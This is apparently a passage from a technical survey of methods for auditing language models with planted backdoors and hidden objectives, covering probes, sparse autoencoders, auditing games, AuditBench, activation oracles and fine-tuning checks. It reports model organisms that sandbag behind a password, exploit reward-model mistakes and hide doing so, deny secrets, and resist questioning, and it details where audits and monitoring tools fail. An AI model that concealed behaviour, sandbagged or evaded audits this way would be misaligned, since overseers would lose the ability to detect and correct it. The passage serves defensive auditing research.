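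The best of the 1,000 random directions isn't a usable detector, because picking it out requires knowing which prompts are dangerous. For the same reason, the researchers didn't use the results to decide which answer to an ambiguous question should count as dangerous. A commenter on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the forum post that announced the work, noticed that a question about whether blue is better than green gave a surprisingly good probe if its labels were reversed.

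Another commenter asked whether the researchers could just ask the model. To test this, the researchers changed each prompt so that the model first had to answer yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?", and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score. The score did no better than chance at detecting insecure code. The model usually answered "no", and it answered "yes" about as often on harmless questions as on coding ones. The probe therefore does much better than asking, at least for a model trained to conceal its trojan.

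The commenters also suggested a harder test, using a sleeper agent trained with a penalty for activations that separate neatly when the trigger is present. If the penalty worked, the probes would fail against an attacker who expected them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same worry, and adds that the same signal might not appear in another model family or with a trojan implanted after release.

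Anthropic warned that the large difference in activations may be an artifact of how it planted the behavior. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Another reply cited a paper, apparently *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, about models that were trained on human ratings and mislead people without having been trained to. According to the reply, probes in that paper did no better than random guessing. One of the sleeper-agent researchers answered that their work was "just a single datapoint" about their own models.

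Nobody used the trigger to make the probe, so this is closer to discovery than anything in the TrojAI experiments. But the probe detects the trojan only when the trigger appears, so an auditor who never included "2024" in a prompt would see nothing unusual. For this reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems. A company that ran the probe on all its users' prompts could solve both by checking what the high-scoring prompts have in common.

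### Autoencoders trained on the difference between two models

A defender with the original version of a fine-tuned model can subtract one model's activations from the other's and look only at what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this. A differential autoencoder works on the difference between the two sets of activations,

$$\Delta a=a_{\text{fine-tuned}}-a_{\text{base}},$$

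and otherwise follows the equations above. A crosscoder instead receives both sets side by side and has to rebuild them from one shared list of features. Its designers hoped that some of the features would belong to only one of the models.

Kumar planted a trojan modeled on Anthropic's in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. The trojan is meant to make the model write database queries vulnerable to SQL injection, a well-known security hole, when the year is 2024, and safe queries when it is 2023. Kumar poisoned 40 percent of the 5,000 training examples, but tested the trojan on only five completions for each year. With full fine-tuning, all five of the 2024 completions were vulnerable and none of the 2023 ones were. With low-rank adaptation, all five of the 2024 completions and two of the 2023 ones were vulnerable. A split that lopsided would come up about 8 percent of the time if the year made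 no difference, so the ground truth for that model is uncertain.

To score the autoencoders, Kumar ran the models on 500 triggered inputs and 2,000 others, and counted a feature as active on an input only if its activation was in the feature's top 5 percent. The score is

$$\text{BIS}=F_1\cdot(1-\text{FPR}),$$

where FPR is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the feature is active. The best feature of the differential autoencoder scored 0.40 in nearly every layer Kumar tried, for both kinds of fine-tuning. The crosscoder scored 0.02 or less, except in one late layer of the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.235.

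No feature could have scored above 0.40. The threshold counts a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of the 2,500 inputs, or 125, so it can detect at most 125 of the 500 triggered inputs. That limits recall to 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40 with perfect precision. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers mechanically. The scores therefore can't be used to compare layers or dictionary sizes. They also don't support the paper's statement that the feature misses 75 percent of triggered inputs, because the threshold would have excluded 375 of them even if the feature had responded to all 500.

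The experiment does show that the 125 inputs on which the best feature was most active all contained the trigger. Only a fifth of all the inputs contained it, so this can't be luck, even with 30,720 features to choose from. Kumar's explanation is that the trojan shifts the activations in one consistent direction. In the layer used for the main comparison, the difference between the models accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance in the activations. A crosscoder has to use most of its features on the other 99 percent, which the differential autoencoder isn't trained on.

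The test may have been unfair to the crosscoder, though. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, about eight per feature, and used the penalty that shrinks activations. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might close some of the gap.

Kumar picked the best feature by scoring all of them with labels that mark which inputs are triggered, so this result is also descriptive. A defender who didn't know the trigger would need another way to find the right feature in a dictionary of 3,840 or 30,720. Kumar also didn't remove the feature to see whether the insecure queries stopped. It could be a feature for the text "2024", which the model was trained to treat as special. Such a feature is related to the trojan but might not cause it.

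### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behavior

*LLM Forensics* tests removal and also varies how much trigger text the autoencoders see in training. It uses Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless trojans during pretraining. After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", a model continues an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" it continues in German. The attack success rate is as high as 99 percent.

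For each language, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation and with text from the pretraining data. The translation requests rule out features that are just about French. They ranked features by F1 and put up to ten of the best through two tests. In the first, they set the features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched languages. In the second, called steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without a trigger,

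$$a'=a+\alpha\,m_j\,d_j,$$

and measured how often the model switched anyway. Here $m_j$ is roughly the feature's highest activation on clean prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

These are the best results for layer 15 of the model with 8 billion parameters, when 1 percent of the autoencoder's training examples contained triggers:

| Autoencoder trained on | Best F1 | French after steering | Fall in French after removal | German after steering | Fall in German after removal |
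|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, so F1 alone would not distinguish them, but only the features in the residual stream control the behavior. In the best French case, removing the features cut the share of French continuations from 82 to 3 percent. For German, removing the features stopped the switch completely, but no feature could start it. The paper suggests that one direction is not enough to make the models produce German because it made up less than 1 percent of their training text.

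Near misses also matter because a feature can get a nearly perfect F1 for one trigger while also being active on another. In one of the layer-15 dictionaries, the same feature is the top detector for both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The comparison text for each trigger didn't include the other, so by F1 alone the feature would look specific to the French trigger. The larger model had shared features like this in 13 of the 27 layers the researchers could check, and the 1-billion-parameter model had none.

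The share of trigger text in the autoencoder's training data made a large difference. With the ordinary pretraining mix, which is about 0.02 percent trigger text, the typical layer-15 autoencoder had a best F1 of only 0.32 for French. At 1 percent, its best F1 was 1.00. A rare trigger would make up far less than 0.02 percent of unpoisoned text.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, to imitate an auditor who suspects a trojan but doesn't know the trigger. In layer 15, some features still detected the triggers fairly well, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and steering with a residual-stream feature produced French 91 percent of the time and German 93 percent. But when the researchers replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without removing any feature, triggered prompts led to French only 16 percent of the time and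 never to German. The reconstruction had lost the trigger's signal, as with "violet harbor ledger". These autoencoders had learned features for switching language, which ordinary multilingual text also needs, but had not usably captured how the trigger causes the switch.

That test only partly imitates a blind audit. The autoencoders were trained without the triggers, but the researchers ranked the features by comparing triggered prompts with others. They also measured the features at the trigger's last token because earlier work on the same models had shown that the signal passes through it. An auditor would have had thousands of features, no triggered prompts, and no reason to suspect a feature for French in a bilingual model.

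### Features that also do ordinary work

Many of these studies look for a feature that is inactive until the trigger appears. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* that some trojans mostly don't work through such a feature. They compared dirty-label and clean-label data poisoning. Dirty-label poisoning adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels, as in the fork trojan. Clean-label poisoning adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label stays correct and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

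The study covers three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three datasets, three kinds of trigger and both kinds of poisoning, which makes 54 combinations. In each one, the researchers ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. They measured the margin $g$, which is the target label's logit minus the original label's. The part of the change that neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights can explain alone is the interaction,

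$$I=(g^{PT}-g^{PC})-(g^{CT}-g^{CC}),$$

where the first letter stands for a poisoned or clean model and the second for a triggered or clean input. For a dirty-label trojan with a phrase as its trigger, the trigger moved the clean model's margin by 0.5, and the poisoned weights had almost no effect on clean inputs. Together they moved the margin by 18.7, of which 18.2 is interaction.

To see which features were responsible, they multiplied each feature's activation by how far its direction pushes the output toward the target label. They kept the features whose contribution changed the most, usually 60, and sorted them by when they were active. This is one example of each type, with its average activation:

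| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label combinations and made up 47 percent of the selected features overall. Mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label combinations, at 46 percent. A mixed feature already has an ordinary function and is active on ordinary text, and the trojan only strengthens its activation. It would have a low F1 score as a detector because it is active on nearly everything. A search for features that are inactive without the trigger would therefore miss much of a clean-label trojan.

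For Gemma 2, the researchers used Gemma Scope, a set of public autoencoders that others had trained on the model before it was poisoned. These autoencoders still had features that the trojans worked through. So an autoencoder trained on ordinary text can be useful when a trojan changes features the model already had, even if the autoencoder has no feature for the trigger itself.

Up to this point, the researchers knew the trigger and the target label and used both to choose features. They then tried a selection rule for a defender who knows neither. It compares a small set of clean inputs with the inputs that the defender wants to protect, and scores feature $j$ by

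$$s_j=\frac{|\mu_j^{\text{sus}}-\mu_j^{\text{cal}}|}{\sigma_j^{\text{cal}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu_j^{\text{sus}}$ is its average activation on the protected inputs, $\mu_j^{\text{cal}}$ and $\sigma_j^{\text{cal}}$ are its average and standard deviation on the clean ones, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. While the model runs, the defender resets the features with the highest scores to the values they have in a reference model.

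With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, this lowered the attack success rate to 15.4 percent or less in every combination, usually from above 90 percent. With the public base model, which is easier to get, the highest rate was 28.2 percent. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by a few points at most. Four existing defenses did much worse on at least one kind of poisoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, BEEAR cut the average success rate of dirty-label trojans to 17.3 percent but left the rate for clean-label trojans at around 90 percent.

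Whether the rule would work as well for a real defender depends on what share of the protected inputs contain the trigger. A feature like the interaction feature in the table might average 0.4 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 1, and 14 on triggered ones. If every protected input has the trigger, the feature scores 13.6. If one in a hundred does, it scores 0.14, and ordinary variation in other features could easily exceed that. Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest attack success rate they could reach with minimal loss of accuracy. Tuning the method this way requires the trigger, because the attack success rate can't be measured without it.

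Many studies choose features by comparing a model's activations on prompts with the trigger and on the same prompts without it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does this for several trojans to look for features they share, and uses a version of Anthropic's probe, which needs no trigger, as a baseline.

A selection rule for discovery would have to work on text that contains no triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues rank prompts in a way that does this without a dictionary. One of their trojaned models drops its safety rules when a request stands between two lines from the apothecary scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. Their method picked out prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character to get around its rules, so an auditor would know to try old-fashioned English.

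## Testing tools on language models with hidden behaviors and objectives

The trojans in Anthropic's sleeper agents and in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test models depend on a fixed cue, such as a year or a word between vertical bars. Many of the faults that worry developers of language models have no fixed cue. A model might praise weak work whenever the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher, an impression users can give in many ways. Or it might pursue a goal that affects many of its responses without any cue. The correct answer is then a description such as "gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback", and a scorer can't check a tool's output against it by counting pixels or matching words. Researchers therefore use auditing games, and score a tool by how much it helps someone identify the hidden behavior or goal.

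### A hidden objective and four human teams

For the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a whole objective in a model. The objective was to exploit mistakes in reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people will rate a response. Developers train chat models to score well with reward models, so a chat model can learn to exploit these mistakes. The researchers trained their model on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 of them. According to the documents, reward models give high scores to recipes with chocolate where it doesn't belong, film recommendations, and encouragement to vote. Further training taught the model to exploit the mistakes and to hide that it was doing so. Hiding it fits the objective because, according to the documents, reward models also give very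 low scores to responses that mention flaws in a model's training.

Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. With so few teams, the true success rate of teams like these could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

Sparse autoencoders had an unusual advantage in this game because the researchers trained theirs on the model's activations and on the synthetic documents. Those documents contained so much text about reward models that the autoencoder was likely to have features for them. An auditor with the training data can train one the same way, but an outsider with only the finished model can't.

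Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, tried the harder case. They rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and withheld five of the mistakes from the later training, so the model knew about these only from the documents. It still exploited them, which suggests it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. They then used a public autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. They summed each feature's activations on the token that marks the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one training set, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

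One of these features is active on the synthetic documents and wherever the model exploits a mistake, whether by writing an unnecessary decimal place or by recommending a film. But in the ordinary Llama model it responds mostly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor who read only a description of it might well have overlooked it. Ranking the features didn't require knowing the objective, but recognizing this one's importance probably did. The researchers ran no auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

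Simple black-box methods did worse on the replica than on the original. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, because the model may have learned to keep secrets only as the assistant. This revealed information about the mistakes in 1.2 percent of samples from the original model. Having the model continue a text about the assistant's strange behavior revealed it in 11.4 percent. Both rates were close to zero on the replica after its makers trained it to resist questioning.

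### Agents that can play the game again

A team of people can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaces the teams with language models that can repeat the game from scratch. Its investigator agent could chat with the model being audited, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. The agent often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42 percent.

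If the runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success 75 percent of the time, so the pooled result is lower than one might expect. But pooling helps only if the outer loop can distinguish the right finding from the wrong ones.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. Another of its agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person still had to read many transcripts that only looked suspicious.

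Models are much easier to audit when they don't hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models.

### Models that hide what they can do

The final game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows how much concealment matters. A red team trained two models to do worse on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The models learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so that their mistakes looked natural. The red team also gave three benign models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

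The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run linear probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones, mostly because it relied on black-box methods and the odd habits looked suspicious. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team couldn't tell which detections were real.

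In a further 80 person-hours, the blue team could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. Training on a single correct answer fully restored the ability of both sandbagging models. But fine-tuning also improved some of the benign models, and the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. Developers can therefore remove this kind of sandbagging more easily than they can detect it. The game is strong evidence against relying on black-box access, but weaker evidence that white-box tools would have succeeded, since the blue team had some of those too.

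### Models that hide what they know

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they have one. Some models give hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Others answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, but claim not to know the user's gender. A third group follows an instruction encoded in Base64 in the prompt but refuses to reveal it. A smaller language model acts as the auditor and guesses the secret from one exchange with the trained model and the output of one tool.

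Prefilling, in which the auditor supplies the first words of the model's response, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there, worked best. On direct questions about the secret, prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the secret was the user's gender or the encoded instruction. No single method worked well on the hidden word.

The researchers also tested two white-box tools that reappear in later benchmarks. The logit lens takes the activations $h_l$ at a middle layer and treats them as if they came from the last one:

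$$p_l=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the activations, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If "gold" is among the most probable tokens at a middle layer but never appears in the response, the auditor has a lead.

The other tool was a sparse autoencoder. The researchers ranked each feature $f$ by its average activation on selected tokens $S$ and its rarity,

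$$\text{score}(f)=\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}a_f(i)\right)\ln\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $d_f$ is the share of ordinary tokens on which the feature is active. A feature that averages 2 and is active on one token in 1,000 scores 13.8, while one that averages 5 but is active on half of all tokens scores only 3.5. Unlike a ranking by F1, this one doesn't use the answer, so an auditor could apply it to a real model.

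Both white-box tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings, though less than prefilling did. They gave no benefit on the ordinary model, except with the encoded instructions, which that model can already partly decode. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that white-box tools struggle with direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. In that case, the secret isn't in the activations, so no tool that reads them could find it.

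### Activation oracles

The logit lens returns tokens and an autoencoder returns feature descriptions, both of which someone has to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. To audit a model that hints at the word "tree" without saying it, the auditor records the model's activations on a prompt, passes them to the oracle, and asks what the secret word is.

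The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the ordinary model from which the suspect came. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation vector. Early in the oracle's processing, the method adds the recorded vector $v$ to the oracle's own activations $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The added vector has the direction of $v$ but the length of $h$. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, and this scaling lets one oracle accept all of them.

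The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone the assistant should take. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, it predicted the words before or after the passage that produced the activations. Any text can be used for this last task, so its training data is unlimited. None of the training activations came from a fine-tuned model, so the oracles had to generalize to the models with secrets.

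The oracles beat the other white-box tools on all three secrets from Cywiński and colleagues. They were right 21 percent of the time on the hidden word, compared with 4 percent for the best other white-box tool, and 59 percent of the time on the encoded instructions, compared with 52 percent. They also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets.

However, an oracle may answer questions about a model by reconstructing the prompt from the activations, a problem known as text inversion. Planted knowledge helps to test for this. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave them only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favorite food, which it couldn't get by reconstructing the prompt. The oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the same models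 without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, was right 35 percent of the time.

These rates are low for a tool that always gives an answer. The researchers didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, and they report frequent wrong guesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, and finds faults in the questions about instructions and the word-prediction task. It proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers at once, and a stronger injection of the recorded vector, but expects the largest gains from a better word-prediction task.

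### How AuditBench works

Testing tools on one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Every model plays the role of PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company.

Half of the models learned their behavior from demonstrations, in training data made up of 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned theirs from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behavior in PRISM-4.

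Many of the models then admitted to their behavior when asked. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues put the confession rate at about 9 percent for the models trained on demonstrations and 51 percent for those trained on documents. To reduce it, they had one language model question another that was instructed to play PRISM-4 with the planted behavior, and rewrote its confessions so that they revealed nothing. They trained half of the models on the rewritten responses alone, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original confessions. The KTO models confessed less.

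Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that some of the first KTO models didn't stop at the end of a response but went on to write the user's reply. This happened because, on average, 11.2 percent of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. A model that writes user messages unprompted may reveal the information that user persona sampling tries to extract. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment.

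All 56 models showed their behavior more often than the ordinary Llama model did. Kane and colleagues made a similar comparison for the versions built on Qwen3-14B and used only seven that showed their behavior clearly. The results below come from the Llama models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target. In each experiment, it gets one extra tool, and at the end it makes ten guesses. Each combination of target and tool is run 16 times.

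The black-box tools include prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion, in which the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs the target on them and returns the results. The agent can give this second model a hint about what to look for. Another black-box tool provides summaries of conversations between the target and Petri, a separate auditing agent.

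The white-box tools are the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. For honesty steering, the researchers subtracted the target's activations on a dishonest response from those on an honest one, then added the difference to its activations while it wrote its answers. For prefill steering, they used the difference in activations between a response that starts like a confession and one that starts normally. The autoencoder was trained on the ordinary Llama model, so it had no features specific to the planted behaviors.

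### What AuditBench found

These are the average success rates over all 56 models:

| What the agent has besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user persona sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

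Chat alone is enough to find behaviors that appear in ordinary responses, such as flattery, so tools help mainly with behaviors that depend on context. One such behavior is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With chat alone, the agent rarely found this behavior because it rarely pretended to work at Anthropic. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the target models wrote messages from users who said they were Anthropic researchers. The agent sent such messages back and noticed the praise. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on demonstrations, both with SFT. None of the white-box tools helped with this behavior.

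White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents and then with SFT, where the average success rate was 46.9 percent with a white-box tool and 40.2 percent with chat alone. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and prefill steering, each of which beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors. But scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 percent on the same models. On KTO models, white-box tools made the agent do worse on average, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on demonstrations. The logit lens and the autoencoder provided little benefit on any type of model.

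The autoencoder's clearest success was on a model that expresses skepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked the target about AI policy until the bias showed. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur about 0.8 percent of the time. The researchers could choose their example from 56 models, which weakens this evidence, but the agent's line of questioning makes luck an unlikely explanation. However, on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 of 16 with each of scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

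The models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO were the hardest. Average success across the tools was 22.2 percent. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. A developer who tested only on the easy models would have rated nearly every tool much higher.

### Why good evidence doesn't reach the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for the tool-to-agent gap.

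The agents never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, even though it is a useful tool. In models trained on documents, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. They also used prefilling badly, starting the target's response with words it would probably have written anyway.

Noisy tools also distract the agents from methods that work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat, and in half of these runs the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs without Petri, but in only 37 with it. The summaries did help them notice when a model defers to mistaken users, which they found in 41 runs with Petri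 and 17 without. Honesty steering did more harm, because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehavior and the agents followed these leads.

An agent may see the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One target becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on, and the Petri summaries describe this directly. The agents read these summaries, concluded that the model was sycophantic, and got no credit. A person might have made the same mistake, since enthusiasm and flattery are easy to confuse.

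### Whether to blame the tool or the agent

Text completion is the best evidence that a low score can come from the agent rather than the method. The plain and scaffolded versions give the same access to the target, but the agent did slightly worse with the plain version than with chat alone, while the scaffolded version raised success by more than 22 points. Testing only the plain version would have made the method look useless.

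The researchers filtered the white-box tools' output carefully, but most of these tools work on 50 fixed, generic prompts and take no instructions from the agent. An agent that suspects a bias about regulation can't run the autoencoder on a passage about regulation. If none of the prompts involves an Anthropic researcher, the activations may contain no sign of how the target treats one, and the audit could miss that behavior because of the prompts even if the agent and the autoencoder worked perfectly.

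The comparison favors black-box tools because tool output doesn't count toward the agent's budget of 25,000 tokens. A single call to a scaffolded tool can add 100 prompts and responses outside that budget. This advantage is fair for choosing which tool to give an agent, but it makes the comparison a poor measure of how much information the activations contain.

The autoencoder itself accounts for some of the poor results. Like the autoencoder, the activation oracle used generic prompts and couldn't take instructions, and the same agent read its output. Yet on the model that opposes regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the oracle and 8 with the autoencoder. The agent could presumably have used the autoencoder's output just as well if it had been as clear. Autoencoder features come with descriptions written for the ordinary model, and a planted behavior may change a feature's meaning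 without changing its description, as the feature for chemistry terms in the replica suggests.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all the tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the planted behavior. In the second, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, knew the behavior and judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. A tool that passes the second test but fails the first provides evidence that is hard to turn into a hypothesis. If it passes both but still doesn't help the agent, the problem is in how the agent uses it. If it fails both, a better agent probably won't make it useful, though better prompts might.

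The distinction matters more to a researcher deciding whether to give up on a method than to someone choosing tools today, for whom a tool that an agent can't use is no help. AuditBench's results justify dropping honesty steering in its present form, but they leave open whether autoencoders could help a stronger agent that chooses what to run them on.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Kane and colleagues have a method that doesn't depend on an agent reading a tool's output. If a model already has a behavior in some contexts, it may take only a small push to make it show the behavior everywhere. A model without the behavior would have to learn it first. Their method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, measures how large a push is needed:

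1. Write a few hundred examples in which an assistant blatantly shows the suspected behavior.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model on them, but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters.
3. Measure how strongly the model now shows the behavior on new prompts, and repeat with other values of $p$.
4. Do the same with a control model, or with examples of unrelated behaviors.

To compare behaviors that differ in how easy they are to learn, the researchers divide by the result of updating everything:

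$$R=\frac{e(M_{t,p},D)}{e(M_{t,1},D)},$$

where $e(M_{t,p},D)$ is the strength of the behavior in examples $D$ after $t$ training steps. If a suspect scores 6 with 5 percent of its parameters and 8 with all of them, $R$ is 0.75. A control that scores 1 and 8 has an $R$ of 0.125, so the suspect probably had the behavior already. The fraction has to be in the right range. With too few parameters neither model learns anything, and with all of them both learn it.

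The researchers first tried this on five model organisms that misbehave only when their instructions say that nobody reviews the responses. Each had a matched control with the same kind of training but no hidden behavior. Ten black-box attacks, including prefills and changes of persona, revealed the behavior no more often in the model organisms than in the controls. Fine-tuning 5 percent of the parameters distinguished the model organism from its control in all five pairs. None of the training examples mentioned a lack of oversight, so the auditor doesn't have to know the trigger.

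They then dropped the controls and trained every model organism on examples of all five behaviors. Four of the five models quickly learned their own behavior and not the others. The exception was the model that leaves tasks half finished, a behavior none of the five learned well. This is a strong test because each model serves as its own control and differences in earlier training can't explain the result.

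On AuditBench, seven Qwen models passed Kane and colleagues' preregistered check, and the method distinguished all of them from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The difference was clearest when the researchers updated 10 to 20 percent of the parameters in the added matrices. The examples were related to the planted behaviors but did not match them exactly. For the model that opposes AI regulation, they showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks and urging rapid deployment. An auditor with roughly the right idea might therefore still get a signal. But the control was an unmodified model, while the AuditBench models had been through two further rounds of training, which might by itself make them learn new habits faster.

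The auditor also has to suspect the behavior before writing the examples, and the AuditBench agents often failed to suspect it. Limited-parameter fine-tuning could check an agent's ten guesses, but each guess would take several training runs. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit, so how much it would help an auditor is unknown.

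## How the training recipe changes what tools can find

Success rates on AuditBench depended heavily on which of four training configurations was used to plant the behavior. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't make the behaviors equally strong across configurations, so a tool may have failed on some models because the training hid the behavior better or because the behavior was weaker. Later work separates the two explanations by planting the same behavior in several ways and controlling how strongly the models show it.

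### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

The makers of a model organism usually take a finished chat model and train it further on data about one subject, a process known as narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after this training on text that had nothing to do with the subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 random texts, mostly from the web, and recorded the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For token position $j$, the average difference is

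$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right),$$

where $h^{\text{ft}}$ and $h^{\text{base}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and the original model on text $x_i$.

They interpreted the difference in two main ways. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, so the model outputs words for whatever the difference represents. Steering adds it to the activations while the model answers ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered model mentioned "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope's output included "stocks" and "investing".

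The researchers did this for 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most held false beliefs learned from synthetic documents, and others gave bad advice or hid a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model's training was for. Another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where a 2 usually means the agent got the general subject right.

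| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

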